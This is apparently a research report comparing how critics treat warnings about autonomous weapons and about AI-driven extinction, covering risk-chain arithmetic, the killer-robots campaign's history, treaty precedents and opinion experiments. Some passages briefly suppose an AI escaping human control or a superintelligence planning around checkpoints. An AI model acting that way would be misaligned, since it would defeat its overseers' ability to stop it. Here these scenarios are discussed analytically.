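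A 17 per cent chance of extinction would be terrifying, so critics need a far lower number to dismiss the scenario. If they were equally doubtful about every step, they would have to dismiss the warning about weapons too. At 0.3 a step, the eight-step chain falls to less than one in 10,000, but the four-step chain also falls below 1 per cent. They can dismiss extinction and keep the warning if they regard one particular step towards extinction as nearly impossible. With seven steps at 0.8 and one at 0.01, extinction has a probability of about 0.2 per cent, while the warning about weapons stays at 41 per cent. Several critics reason like this. Bishop denies that a computer could ever match a human mind, and Buolamwini doesn't expect a superintelligent agent to threaten us. Their judgement about that single step explains their position much better than the length of the chain does.

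People who fear extinction can also reply that nobody should multiply along one chain when there are several ways for a disaster to happen. An AI could escape control, terrorists could use one to make a pathogen, or governments could gradually give up so much to automated systems that they can't take it back. The risk is then the probability that at least one of these happens. With three routes of eight steps each, independent of one another and again at an invented 0.8 a step, it is

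1 − (1 − 0.17)³ ≈ 42 per cent

which is slightly more than the single chain of four steps. The longer story has caught up without any step becoming more likely.

The total assumes that the routes are independent, but routes to extinction tend to share steps, such as the arrival of much more capable AI or the failure of governments to respond. If the three routes have their first four steps in common and separate only afterwards, the total drops to about 33 per cent. Someone who regards a shared step as nearly impossible will reject all three routes. The reply also applies to autonomous weapons, which could do great harm through easier wars, accidental escalation, or a dictator who no longer needs soldiers to fire on a crowd. Having several routes can therefore raise either risk, and it favours the extinction case only if extinction has more routes, or more independent ones.

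### Two forecasts in one film

*Slaughterbots* makes two predictions that need very different amounts of evidence: that armies will use weapons that select and attack people without further human intervention, and that such weapons will become weapons of mass destruction. A person can easily accept the first and reject the second, as Scharre does. In 2020 he treated the arrival of autonomous weapons as a real prospect and thought the worry about dictators was valid. He later told 80,000 Hours that combat could become too fast for people to control. In *'Don't Fear the Robopocalypse'* (2018), he favoured robot sentries and robot teammates for soldiers, but wanted people to stay involved in decisions to use lethal force.

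The critics mostly accept the forecast that autonomous weapons will be used, and Buolamwini's and Suchman's warnings depend only on that forecast. Sharkey's comment for the film's launch, which Cussins quotes, doesn't mention mass destruction. He wanted to stop machines from selecting targets and applying force without human deliberation, and to keep meaningful human control over every attack, a standard that even a single autonomous weapon would violate.

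There are exceptions. Asaro expected that a small group could use robots to cause mass casualties, which amounts to the mass-destruction forecast. Richards and colleagues also consider mass destruction, but they don't predict that anyone will build such weapons. Toby Walsh, in the same announcement as Sharkey, called them future "weapons of terror", but he doesn't dismiss extinction.

In its early material, the campaign warned that a robot might shoot a child holding a toy gun. Russell came to think this emphasis on accidental targets was a strategic mistake, because governments could answer that better software would make fewer errors, and because it drew attention away from how the weapons would affect the balance of power. He hoped governments would see that preventing cheap mass destruction was in their own interest. In his film he therefore predicted that the weapons would make such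 destruction possible, an argument many of his allies hadn't relied on.

A 2019 proposal shows how much the two forecasts differ in practice. Tegmark invited supporters and opponents of the weapons to his house in Boston, where they considered banning only those below a certain size and explosive payload. Such a ban would rule out swarms of small drones that hunt people but let the major powers keep their autonomous tanks, submarines and fighter aircraft. It would solve most of the problem for somebody who mainly fears mass destruction, but very little of it for Sharkey. Russell thought the ban better than nothing but far from ideal, because countries would in effect have accepted that machines may decide whom to kill.

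This makes the critics look more consistent than they do at first. To accept the forecast of use, they only have to believe that armies will buy something useful that engineers nearly know how to make. Predicting a new weapon of mass destruction is bolder and more like predicting extinction. Few critics have made that prediction, though some people who worry about extinction have. The essay *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* calls certain types a "nascent catastrophic risk".

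It also limits what a concrete mechanism can explain. The forecast that these weapons would be used was already concrete before the film, since Sharkey had read the US Air Force's plans and Russell had listed the components for diplomats. The film added pictures of a massacre. Vivid details can make a story feel more plausible even though, by the multiplication above, each extra event it requires makes it less probable. Those pictures can't have persuaded critics who accepted the warning in 2007 or 2015.

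### Checkpoints before mass destruction

Critics who trust people to intervene before AI causes extinction ought to apply the same checkpoints argument to a weapon of mass destruction. Scharre lists several possible interventions. Governments can decline to mass-produce tiny killing machines. They can also guard their stocks, invest in defences, and have the police look for anyone preparing an attack with thousands of drones. Russell mentions that manufacturers could check their customers, as chemical companies do, and that drones could have a remote kill switch or be built not to leave the country where they were sold. He warns that people can defeat any of them, but thinks these measures are worth having.

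The argument is stronger here than against a superintelligence, which could plan around any checkpoint that came after it was built. A drone swarm won't do that because it follows instructions, and the people who launch it are no cleverer than the people trying to stop them. Defenders who fail once can study what happened and do better, as both armies in Ukraine have done. A disaster that killed half a city would be appalling, but it would leave governments in place to respond.

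Two features of the weapons count against this optimism. Checkpoints work best when people can see that they have reached one, and Russell's point about scale is that they may not. An army that uses ten autonomous drones one month and a hundred the next never has to make a decision that looks like building a weapon of mass destruction. Governments also have a reason to let the weapons past the first checkpoint, the decision to mass-produce them, because a government that expects its enemies to do so will want them too. Harvard International Review's *Evolving Technology, Confidence-Building Measures, and Autonomous Weapons* quotes Scharre asking whether there are any limits on which the United States, Russia and China could agree. If there aren't, several of the checkpoints depend on governments that would rather not use them to stop the weapons.

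Richards and colleagues hold that a ban on autonomous weapons is itself a checkpoint. If so, someone can sign a petition for the ban without thinking mass destruction likely, as long as they think it is bad enough to prevent and that stopping production is easier than shooting down swarms. The same reasoning could also support a ban on superintelligence, where Swoboda and colleagues take only the checkpoint before anyone builds the machine seriously. A critic who supports the weapons ban for this reason but opposes a ban on superintelligence has to argue that superintelligence is too improbable to justify a ban, or that the ban would do damage of its own.

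## How a weapon not yet built became a disarmament cause

When Noel Sharkey began asking for international law on armed robots in 2007, the organisations that campaigned against landmines and cluster bombs were not interested. Some of their staff objected that his warning was science fiction and that people in war zones had worse things to fear, much as critics now object to warnings about extinction. By April 2013 many of the same organisations were campaigning for a ban.

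Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, was studying these organisations while they changed their minds. In *“Lost” Causes* (2014), she set out to explain why activists take up some problems and neglect others that seem just as serious. She and her colleagues used surveys and activist groups' websites to see which issues were getting attention, and focus groups to find out what practitioners thought. She also followed three causes over several years, which she describes on the blog Duck of Minerva. One group wanted armies to compensate civilians harmed in lawful operations, another wanted to end the circumcision of baby boys, and Sharkey and his colleagues wanted to ban autonomous weapons. For a later article, *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), she interviewed leading campaigners and observed key campaign events.

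Carpenter (2011), in *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda*, contrasted two weapons that governments had banned, landmines and blinding lasers, with two that activists had largely left alone, autonomous weapons and depleted uranium (a dense metal used in armour-piercing shells). Researchers often start from a successful campaign and look back for its causes, but she studied autonomous weapons when the cause looked like a failure. She therefore knew what people in the leading organisations thought of the weapons before they had any reason to remember it differently. However, she sometimes took part in the meetings she was studying, and her sympathies are plainly with the campaigners.

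### Years of refusal

Academics had been calling for a ban since at least 2004. In 2009 Sharkey, the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow founded ICRAC, which later published the Maven letter. According to *‘Targeting Lethal Weapons’* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen, 2019), the founders first looked for support from powerful disarmament groups. Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) both declined.

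In the same year, Carpenter put the question to people at the leading organisations. She recalls in the opening pages of her book, which she posted on Duck of Minerva, that many were bemused. They pointed out that nobody had developed or deployed the weapons and that civilians in war zones faced far more serious threats. One told her, "You don't need a norm for science fiction." As late as spring 2011, no non-governmental organisation (NGO) had the weapons formally on its agenda.

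None of the three explanations easily accounts for these refusals. In 2009 it was already clear that armies would deploy the weapons. Sharkey had explained how the robots would kill the wrong people, and the ban on blinding lasers was fourteen years old. The people he approached knew more about weapons treaties than almost anyone. If a human deployer, a concrete mechanism and a precedent were enough to make people accept a forecast, they should have accepted this one. Perhaps they believed him and gave the problem a low priority, but calling it "science fiction" suggests that they didn't believe him.

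In September 2011 the ICRC's president, Jakob Kellenberger, discussed autonomous weapons in a speech at San Remo. A month later the subject appeared in a Human Rights Watch internal planning memo, which staff passed around for about a year without much urgency. On 5 March 2012 Article 36, a new organisation founded by two veterans of the campaign against cluster bombs, became the first NGO to call publicly for a ban. Human Rights Watch then started work on a report. Representatives of seven organisations met in New York on 17 November and agreed to form a coalition. Two days later Human Rights Watch published the report, *Losing Humanity*, which it had written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic.

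The coalition launched its campaign outside Parliament in London on 23 April 2013, with a friendly robot handing out stickers. Thirty NGOs had attended a conference beforehand, and 29 organisations had joined the coalition by mid-May. Crootof (2015) writes in *The Killer Robots Are Here* that a ban went from a proposal in an NGO's report to the subject of an international meeting of over eighty states in little more than a year.

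### Why the others followed

According to Carpenter, a handful of well-connected organisations decide which causes the rest will hear about. Activists rarely have access to governments, so they have to persuade an organisation that does. Its staff receive far more proposals than they can take up, and they choose partly on merit and partly on who is proposing the cause and how well it fits their existing issues and partners. If they adopt it, other groups take the cause more seriously and join. On the day *Losing Humanity* came out, Carpenter wrote on Duck of Minerva that the presence or absence of Human Rights Watch and the ICRC was the most important variable in whether a weapons campaign became prominent. She correctly expected many of Human Rights Watch's former partners to follow its lead.

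Human Rights Watch had also narrowed the argument. People had been confusing autonomous weapons with remotely piloted drones, and their objections ranged from robots' inability to recognise civilians to the danger that robots would make war more likely. The report concentrated on weapons without a human in the loop and on protecting civilians, which humanitarian lawyers and soldiers care about. One reader of Carpenter's post complained that this made the case depend on guesses about what machines can't do and wasn't what really worried people. She replied that experienced campaigners often use only the part of an argument most likely to persuade a particular audience. The campaign's published case is therefore a poor guide to why its members accepted the warning.

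Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen doubt that the gatekeepers had so much power. They point out that Kellenberger's speech was hardly a call to action, since he asked his audience to consider that autonomous weapons might spare civilians. They think campaigners' careers and competition between organisations explain more. The people who had run the campaigns against landmines and cluster bombs moved from one organisation to another, kept in touch, and periodically needed a new issue that suited their skills. When Article 36 called for a ban, Human Rights Watch had to move quickly if it wanted to lead. A ban also suited these campaigners better than regulation, which would have required technical arguments about degrees of autonomy. "We don't do arms control," said Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, the campaign's coordinator. Of the eight groups on the steering committee at the launch, seven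 had been closely involved in the landmine campaign or had leaders who had been.

Neither explanation fully fits the campaign against autonomous weapons. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen expect a new campaign to begin when an old one ends and frees its staff, but they acknowledge that campaigns on nuclear weapons and on explosives in towns were already taking up much of the available time. The memo's timing slightly favours Carpenter's explanation, because the memo came a month after Kellenberger's speech and five months before Article 36 said anything in public. But if the speech made such a difference, it is odd that the memo then went around the office for a year.

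Both accounts concentrate on which people and organisations promoted the cause, and give little weight to new evidence about robots. This suggests another reason why ethics critics might treat the two warnings differently. By the time most of them commented on autonomous weapons, one of the best-known human rights organisations already backed the warning. They heard the extinction warning from AI executives and from organisations they associated with longtermism. Carpenter studied organisations, not individual critics, so applying her findings to critics is a guess. This explanation can't be right about Sharkey, who reached his view years before any such organisation shared it. It is more plausible for Buolamwini, who recommends the campaign by name.

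### The charge of science fiction

After the campaign began, its opponents accused it of using films to scare people. *Greg McNeal on Human Rights Watch and "Killer Robots"* (Wittes, 2013) quotes McNeal's attack on the organisation in Forbes. Tom Malinowski of Human Rights Watch had defended an alarming letter as a fundraising appeal and admitted that armies were far from sending killer robots to confront mothers and children. McNeal replied that the organisation's own experts used the same language in a video and in articles. Stephen Goose, who directed its arms division, had written of the robots' "march from science fiction to reality". At the Geneva talks in May 2014, the roboticist Ronald Arkin complained of "hype", and another expert showed a picture from *Terminator 2* on his first slide, then promised to be objective.

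Carpenter replied to these charges in Good Authority's *The SkyNet factor* (2014). She had found that the films hindered the campaigners. Journalists were already putting Terminators in reports about military robots in 2007, six years before the campaign's launch, and disarmament groups turned ICRAC down partly because they feared looking ridiculous. The earliest NGO statement on the weapons included a defensive sentence for readers who might dismiss them as science fiction. In arguments on the floor in Geneva, only speakers defending the weapons mentioned the Terminator or RoboCop.

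Campaigners deliberately chose a harmless robot, David Wreckham, as their mascot, and they spoke to diplomats about proportionality, distinction and "fully autonomous weapons". They kept the phrase "killer robots" for the public because people would understand it and opponents were going to bring up the films anyway. Marc Garlasco, a veteran of earlier campaigns, cited a character in *Game of Thrones* who advises people to wear an insult as armour.

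Carpenter writes that, apart from its name, the campaign generally avoided science fiction metaphors, which makes the campaigners sound slightly more restrained than they were. *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* lists two 2014 pieces by Wareham in its references, "Robocop Hits the Right Messages" on the campaign's website and "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots" for Human Rights Watch. Three years later the campaign, by then evidently more willing to use fiction, hosted the event at which Russell showed *Slaughterbots*.

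She found that the organisations that turned ICRAC down were reluctant to be seen repeating its warning because it was familiar from films. Their reluctance eased after a respected organisation had endorsed it. Critics who compare extinction scenarios to science fiction may feel the same embarrassment. That embarrassment has no bearing on whether the scenarios are true, since screenwriters have imagined both dangers.

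### Weapons already doing harm

The staff who told Carpenter about more serious threats were making a version of the distraction argument, and she thought they had raised a real puzzle. In *The Politics of Advocacy*, published in World Politics Review, she asks why humanitarian groups chose to campaign against a weapon that didn't exist and that the public had barely heard of. They could have campaigned against depleted uranium, which is said to have harmed the health of thousands of people, or against drones, which already worried the public. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen warn more generally that competition can push organisations into campaigns with too little money or political support, and that such campaigns divert attention from other causes.

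It is hard to show that the campaign against killer robots drew attention away from present harms. Before 2013, activists were neglecting both depleted uranium and autonomous weapons, so the new campaign can't have been the original cause of the neglect of depleted uranium. Work on present harms also continued. Article 36, which helped to start the campaign against killer robots, was coordinating a network against the use of explosive weapons in towns and cities. The campaign against nuclear weapons got its treaty in 2017. We can't tell whether these other campaigns would have achieved more without the one against killer robots, and Swoboda and colleagues' reply to the distraction argument has the same gap.

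Some supporters instead answered the complaint by arguing that part of the problem already existed. Article 36 compared autonomous weapons to weapons that go off when a victim comes near, and to sensor-fuzed weapons, which strike when their sensors detect something that resembles a target. When a reader of Duck of Minerva asked whether humanitarians shouldn't concentrate on the "here and now", Carpenter replied that sensor-fuzed weapons were here and now. *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* likewise argues that "stupid" autonomous weapons need attention regardless of what more sophisticated ones may do later.

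A critic who joined the campaign for this reason could consistently keep arguing that extinction warnings are a distraction, because joining hadn't required accepting a forecast. But Human Rights Watch made the case differently, and in 2015 it was still telling governments that fully autonomous weapons "do not exist yet".

### Law made in advance

Campaigners' favourite example of a successful forecast was the ban on blinding lasers. Sweden and Switzerland took up the idea in 1986, and the ICRC held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991. In October 1995 the members of the CCW adopted a protocol against laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, a 2015 memorandum written with the Harvard clinic, presents the protocol as a model for a ban on killer robots. Many of the arguments against the two weapons were the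 same. The ICRC warned that the lasers would cost no more than an ordinary rifle and that companies were about to manufacture and export them on a large scale. Experts at its meetings expected terrorists and repressive governments to get hold of them. After the vote, China celebrated the protocol as the first ban on an inhumane weapon before anyone had used it.

Blinding lasers had also once seemed too futuristic. Diplomats who discussed them in the 1970s treated them as one of several future weapons, less urgent than napalm, which was already burning people. The issue gained more support when it was raised again, partly because the technology had advanced and partly because everyone knows what blindness is. The ICRC's publicity illustrated the injury with photographs of soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War.

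China was not quite right about the history. Carpenter writes on Duck of Minerva that the Hague conference of 1899 outlawed dum-dum bullets, which flatten inside the body, before armies used them widely against each other. The British had already used them in colonial wars, so the ban was preemptive only from a European point of view.

The laws of war even require governments to think ahead. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977), from which the NGO takes its name, requires a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers therefore have to judge the weapon by what it would probably do. Each government conducts its own review and needn't publish it, and the article does not itself ban any weapon.

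Opponents of a treaty can also use this rule to argue that a new ban is unnecessary. If governments must already reject unlawful weapons, and robots can't tell a civilian from a soldier, then existing law forbids relying on them to do so. States heard the same objection about lasers, and Human Rights Watch quotes Sweden's 1994 reply that a general principle isn't enough when governments need a definite conclusion about a new weapon. The organisation also relied on the Martens Clause of 1899, which leaves people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" in cases that no treaty covers. Lawyers disagree about how much force the clause has, but it allows campaigners to object to a weapon before it has harmed anyone.

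Armies also had precedents for autonomous weapons. A landmine explodes under whoever steps on it, without anyone deciding to kill that particular person. Automatic air defences choose among approaching missiles faster than a crew could. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) points out that a broad definition of autonomous weapons includes these defences, along with missiles that home in on enemy radar. Such weapons make it easy to believe that armies will give machines more to do, but they don't settle whether this is bad. People who think first of mines, which have maimed civilians for generations, will want a treaty, while those who think first of a navy's automatic gun may wonder, as Galliott did, what the fuss is about.

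### Where the analogies break down

The political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer compared the campaign against autonomous weapons with those against landmines and blinding lasers, and concluded in 2020 that it had copied them too closely. It argued mainly that the weapons are indiscriminate, sought a ban, and began within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) while keeping open the option of leaving, as the landmine campaign had done.

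*How (not) to stop the killer robots*, published by Rosert's institute, IFSH in Hamburg, argues that states can't ban autonomous weapons as a category. Inspectors can count and destroy mines, but autonomy is a way of choosing targets that an army can build into a tank, a missile or a small drone. Autonomy is also harder to explain than an exploding mine and less obviously illegal.

In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, Rosert and Sauer point out a further weakness in the argument about civilians. If a weapon is condemned because it can't distinguish civilians from combatants, it becomes acceptable once people think it can. Software might learn to do this, though a mine never will. Rosert and Sauer would rather campaigners argue that letting a machine decide whom to kill violates human dignity, an objection that would hold even if the machine were very accurate. They recommend a positive duty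 to keep humans in control instead of a ban, and they want supporters to challenge the CCW's consensus rule from within and push for a majority vote.

They support regulation. Sauer, identified in *Stepping back from the brink* as a member of ICRAC, which helped found the campaign, considers it imperative. Rebecca Crootof, a legal scholar, also wants new rules but finds the comparison with lasers weak. In *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015), she objects that Human Rights Watch ignored crucial differences between the two bans.

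Armies probably wanted blinding lasers less than they want autonomous weapons. Carpenter says blinding lasers had considerable military value, but other scholars think they had hardly any. The protocol was also easy to sign. It covers only lasers designed to blind people, so a laser that blinds someone by accident doesn't violate it. A commenter on Duck of Minerva, who says he knew one of the negotiators, asks what state wouldn't have agreed to that. He adds that an earlier CCW protocol, against fragments that X-rays can't detect, prohibited something nobody was making. Another commenter thinks autonomous weapons are so much more useful than lasers or dum-dums that the comparison may not help. If they are right, governments gave up a weapon they could easily do without, which tells us little about whether they will give up one they want.

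Campaigners have since moved towards Rosert and Sauer on what a treaty should contain and away from them on how to negotiate it. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New Report Identifies More Effective Routes to Protecting Civilians, Avoiding Insecurity* (2022) describes a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and require meaningful human control over the others. But the clinic and Human Rights Watch also proposed moving the negotiations out of the CCW, on the model of the treaties on landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’* recounts that opponents of landmines and of cluster munitions each gave up on the CCW after a single failure, while the campaign against killer robots stayed for ten years.

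### Precedents for the harm and for the remedy

People discussing autonomous weapons use "precedent" in two senses. It can mean that a similar weapon has already hurt people, as mines did, or that governments have already agreed to prevent one, as they did with blinding lasers. A critic may care about only one of these.

Precedents for a ban don't explain much about why these critics accept warnings about autonomous weapons. Those who reject extinction scenarios seldom cite past treaties when they write about weapons. Sharkey, Bishop and Buolamwini write mainly about what unintelligent machines would do to people. Walsh and Bengio did cite earlier treaties in support of a ban, but neither dismisses extinction. Crootof and Sauer show that one can find the standard analogies unconvincing and still take the weapons seriously. Past treaties would also support a ban on superintelligence almost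 as well. The 2023 pause letter mentioned society's restraint over human cloning, but it did not persuade ethics critics.

Human Rights Watch also published its memorandum on lasers only in November 2015, three years after it had called for a ban on killer robots. Its staff had known the laser story long before then, and some may have had it in mind in 2012, but it had not moved them in 2009. The memorandum looks more like an argument for diplomats than a record of how the organisation came to its view. Earlier campaigns probably mattered in a more practical way. Wareham told Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen that the landmine campaign was the "backbone" of campaigners' later work, meaning the partners and working relationships it had left behind.

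Precedent for the harm is a better explanation. Armies have used weapons that kill without a decision about each victim, whereas no AI has ever taken control from humanity. Someone who wants a warning to resemble something that has already happened will accept the warning about autonomous weapons and reject the one about extinction. But the staff who dismissed Sharkey in 2009 had spent years working on mines, and they apparently didn't see his robots as a kind of mine. Article 36 made that connection in 2012. People treat an old case as a precedent if they think it is similar enough, and they may judge the similarity after deciding whether to worry.

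The 2023 extinction statement also invoked familiar disasters by putting AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. Pandemics have killed millions, the atomic bombs of 1945 destroyed two cities, and governments have built institutions to deal with both dangers. These were precedents of a sort, but Sharkey still answered that there was no evidence of any existential threat. He could fairly say that neither case resembles a machine escaping its makers. The comparison shows only that governments can treat a catastrophe as a priority before it happens.

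No two countries have ever fought a full-scale nuclear war, yet critics don't call the fear of one speculative. This is a problem for anyone who insists on a precedent for the harm. Bishop thought that armed robots might start a nuclear war, and Richards and colleagues worried about AI in a nuclear strike system. They don't need to have seen such a war, because the warheads exist and people have seen what a single bomb does. Before 2020, mines and air defences could provide similar evidence for the danger of autonomous weapons. In 2023, the only comparable evidence for the danger of superintelligence was AI systems that the critics considered unimpressive.

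Some people who fear extinction from AI would like a weapons treaty to serve in turn as a precedent for governing superintelligence. One commenter on *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk* expects each international agreement to make others easier, and doubts that governments have a fixed supply of goodwill for them. An ethics critic who campaigns against killer robots would then be helping to set that precedent without believing that superintelligence will ever exist. The precedent does not exist yet, because the members of the CCW were still negotiating in 2026.

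## What surveys and experiments show

To test Human Rights Watch's claim that the public found killer robots revolting, Carpenter surveyed a sample of Americans about fully autonomous weapons in 2013, the year the campaign against them began. About 55 per cent opposed the weapons. In Duck of Minerva's *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), she added that most military personnel were also opposed, and that people who weren't sure leaned towards precaution. Soldiers, veterans and their families objected more strongly than everyone else, and active-duty troops objected most of all, according to Carpenter's *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013). Opposition was also higher among people with more education and those who followed the news closely.

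Nobody had yet reported an autonomous weapon in combat, so Carpenter's respondents were judging a future possibility. But Carpenter asked whether they approved of the weapons, while this report asks why critics believe warnings about autonomous weapons and doubt those about extinction. Someone can oppose a weapon while doubting that anybody will ever build it. Almost nobody approves of human extinction, so asking about approval there would tell us little. Most research on autonomous weapons measures approval, so it gives only indirect evidence about why people believe a forecast.

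Most participants in the studies below were members of the public, many of them American, and none of the studies sampled AI ethics critics. The experiments show which features of a scenario change people's minds, but to apply the results to critics, we have to assume that they respond to the same features.

### When rivals have the weapons

The political scientist Michael Horowitz suspected that opposition depended on how the question was asked. In an experiment he published in 2016, he repeated a version of Carpenter's question and also gave people reasons why the weapons might be needed. He explains in Duck of Minerva's *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) that support rose when he presented the weapons as more necessary, for example because rivals had them. He said in a talk that people's moral qualms went away if adversaries were already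 developing and deploying the technology, according to a student newspaper report, The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*.

Carpenter criticised his method, but he thought they agreed on a good deal. She had measured what people think without being given any context, and he wanted to know what they would think once politicians supplied it.

The result complicates the explanation that a warning is more persuasive when it involves a human culprit with a familiar motive. People who hear that a rival army is deploying the weapons can identify both, and they may take the danger seriously. But they respond by wanting the weapons for their own side, while the critics want a treaty. A human deployer may therefore make a forecast believable without turning people against the weapon.

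### Accuracy matters more than blame

Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka compared three of the campaigners' arguments: that the weapons make mistakes, that nobody would be responsible for the deaths, and that death by algorithm violates human dignity. They surveyed 999 American adults online in June 2022 for *Algorithmic Aversion*. Participants read about a United Nations operation against Boko Haram in Nigeria, in which a commander wants to attack a suspected training camp in a village. The commander can send either a remotely piloted drone or one that chooses its own target. Participants said which they would prefer.

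The researchers randomly assigned participants to five groups. The control group read nothing about how often each drone mistakes civilians for insurgents. Of three other groups, one read that the risk was equal for both drones, one that it was somewhat higher for the piloted drone, and one that it was much higher for the piloted drone. The fifth group read that the risk was equal and that officers in the chain of command would answer for any unlawful killing of civilians.

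Only 7 per cent of the control group chose the autonomous drone. When the risks were equal, the odds of choosing it doubled, and when the piloted drone was somewhat more dangerous to civilians, the odds rose about tenfold again. Odds are the share who choose something divided by the share who don't, so we can roughly work out the percentages:

control: 0.07 / 0.93 ≈ 0.075

equal risk: 0.075 × 2.01 ≈ 0.15, or about 13 per cent

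somewhat higher risk from the piloted drone: 0.15 × 10.24 ≈ 1.55, or about 61 per cent

Making the piloted drone much more dangerous had little further effect. A substantial minority still preferred a human pilot even though they knew more civilians would probably die.

The control group had apparently assumed that the autonomous drone would make more mistakes. The researchers asked another 300 Americans to guess the risk of hitting the wrong target, and the answers were about 55 per cent for the autonomous drone and 37 per cent for the piloted one. Many of the reasons participants wrote down also concerned errors. One person didn't believe AI was "advanced enough to properly distinguish between targets yet".

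This closely resembles Sharkey's view in 2007. Error had the clearest effect on these participants, though none of the three explanations includes it. If critics respond in the same way, Sharkey's low opinion of AI explains his views better than concerns about blame do.

Telling people about accountable officers made no significant difference to whether they chose the autonomous drone. This counts against two opposite ideas about responsibility. If having someone to blame makes a weapon seem more threatening, fewer people should have chosen the drone when told about the officers. If people fear autonomous weapons because nobody could be punished, more should have chosen it. In a separate survey of 1,037 Americans, 57 per cent thought it would be harder to hold anyone legally accountable for civilians killed by an autonomous drone, and 55 per cent said the same of moral responsibility. But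 people who thought so were no less likely to choose the autonomous drone.

However, the experiment doesn't refute the deployer explanation. The researchers varied what people knew about accountability, but every version of the story had a commander who decided to attack. To remove the human deployer, they would have needed a version in which the drone took off by itself.

A month later, 836 of the participants came back and answered questions that measured their concern for dignity. They said whether even terrorists deserve dignity, whether only humans should be allowed to kill humans, and whether a machine that carried out executions in prisons would violate a prisoner's dignity more seriously than a human executioner would. Those who cared more about dignity were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone. But many seem to have set the concern aside when the piloted drone was more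 likely to kill civilians. In the larger survey, 71 per cent thought neither kind of drone was worse for human dignity, although 41 per cent considered it less ethical for a computer program to do the killing.

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka cite polls that Ipsos conducted for Human Rights Watch in many countries, in which about 61 per cent of respondents opposed the weapons. In the 2020 poll, 66 per cent of the opponents said that letting machines decide to kill would cross a moral line, and 53 per cent said that the weapons would be unaccountable. Yet in the experiment, a modest difference in accuracy changed many people's choice. The participants may have sincerely held the moral objection and still have considered civilian deaths worse. Critics' published reasons could mislead us in the same way, since a writer seldom has to choose between two objections in an essay.

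Rosendorf, Smetana, Vranka and Anja Dahlmann tested the same idea in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, and found that information about the risk of hitting the wrong target had similar effects in all four countries. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons*, whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Chinese respondents were more supportive of autonomous weapons overall.

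### Films and the phrase "killer robots"

In 2013 Carpenter also tested part of the charge that the campaign was scaring people with science fiction. She called the weapons "killer robots" for some respondents and "fully autonomous weapons" for others. The name didn't change how many people opposed them or supported a campaign for a ban. She concluded on Duck of Minerva that people fear killer robots because the robots themselves are scary, not because of the label.

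She and Kevin Young then tested whether the films themselves affect opinion, in an experiment they published in 2018 and summarised for Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular science fiction films and series they had seen, including several about killer robots. Half answered before giving their opinion of autonomous weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and half answered afterwards. On average, neither the order of the questions nor the phrase "killer robots" made a significant difference to people's opinions.

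People who had seen many science fiction films were more opposed to autonomous weapons, especially if they had just answered questions about the films. The effect was limited to the most devoted fans. Researchers can't randomly assign people's viewing histories, so we don't know whether the films made fans wary or whether wary people enjoy such films. Few respondents mentioned science fiction when explaining their fears in their own words.

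Almost every American can picture a Terminator, but reminding people of one had no measurable effect on most of them. This counts against the idea that people accept warnings about autonomous weapons because they can picture them. But picturing a robot is different from understanding how a weapon works. Young and Carpenter reminded people of robots they had seen on a screen and didn't explain how a real weapon would find its target, whereas Russell explained this to the diplomats in 2015. They also didn't test *Slaughterbots*.

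The questions covered only weapons, so we can't tell whether science fiction fans also worried more about extinction. They probably did, since robots in films often turn on all of humanity. If so, a taste for science fiction would make people accept both warnings, and it couldn't explain why the critics accept only one.

Films may matter more in other countries, or through the stories people already know. A chapter by Ingvild Bode and Shimona Mohan in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (Bächle and Bareis, 2025) draws on a survey about four narratives of weaponised AI in India and how familiar they are. Familiarity alone doesn't show that a story has changed anyone's mind. The book's editors write that it often remains unclear which technologies people mean by autonomous weapons, and that people fill the gap with imagination. This matters for every poll on the subject. One respondent who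 opposes "autonomous weapons" may be thinking of a small drone and another of an army of metal soldiers, which is a much bolder forecast and nearly as bold as the ones critics reject.

### The same people on both risks

Between January and March 2026, Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries about AI in general and its military uses. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) used the survey to study whether people judge military AI as a kind of AI, as a moral problem about machines that kill, or as a form of military power. They also asked the same people about the two risks that critics treat differently, human extinction from AI and autonomous weapons.

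Respondents rated several statements from 1 to 7, including that "unchecked AI development could pose existential threats to humanity" and that using lethal autonomous weapons is morally unacceptable. They also rated how appropriate it would be for an AI-controlled defence system to detect and destroy enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention. The table gives the average ratings, with 4 as the midpoint.

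| Country | AI could pose existential threats | Autonomous weapons are morally unacceptable | Autonomous defence system is appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 4.89 | 4.98 | 4.98 |
| Finland | 5.54 | 5.43 | 4.22 |
| France | 5.65 | 5.39 | 4.42 |
| Germany | 5.03 | 5.65 | 4.15 |
| Italy | 4.85 | 5.73 | 4.65 |
| Spain | 5.40 | 5.71 | 4.87 |
| Taiwan | 5.33 | 5.36 | 5.06 |
| United Kingdom | 5.60 | 5.52 | 3.89 |
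| United States | 5.59 | 5.15 | 4.31 |

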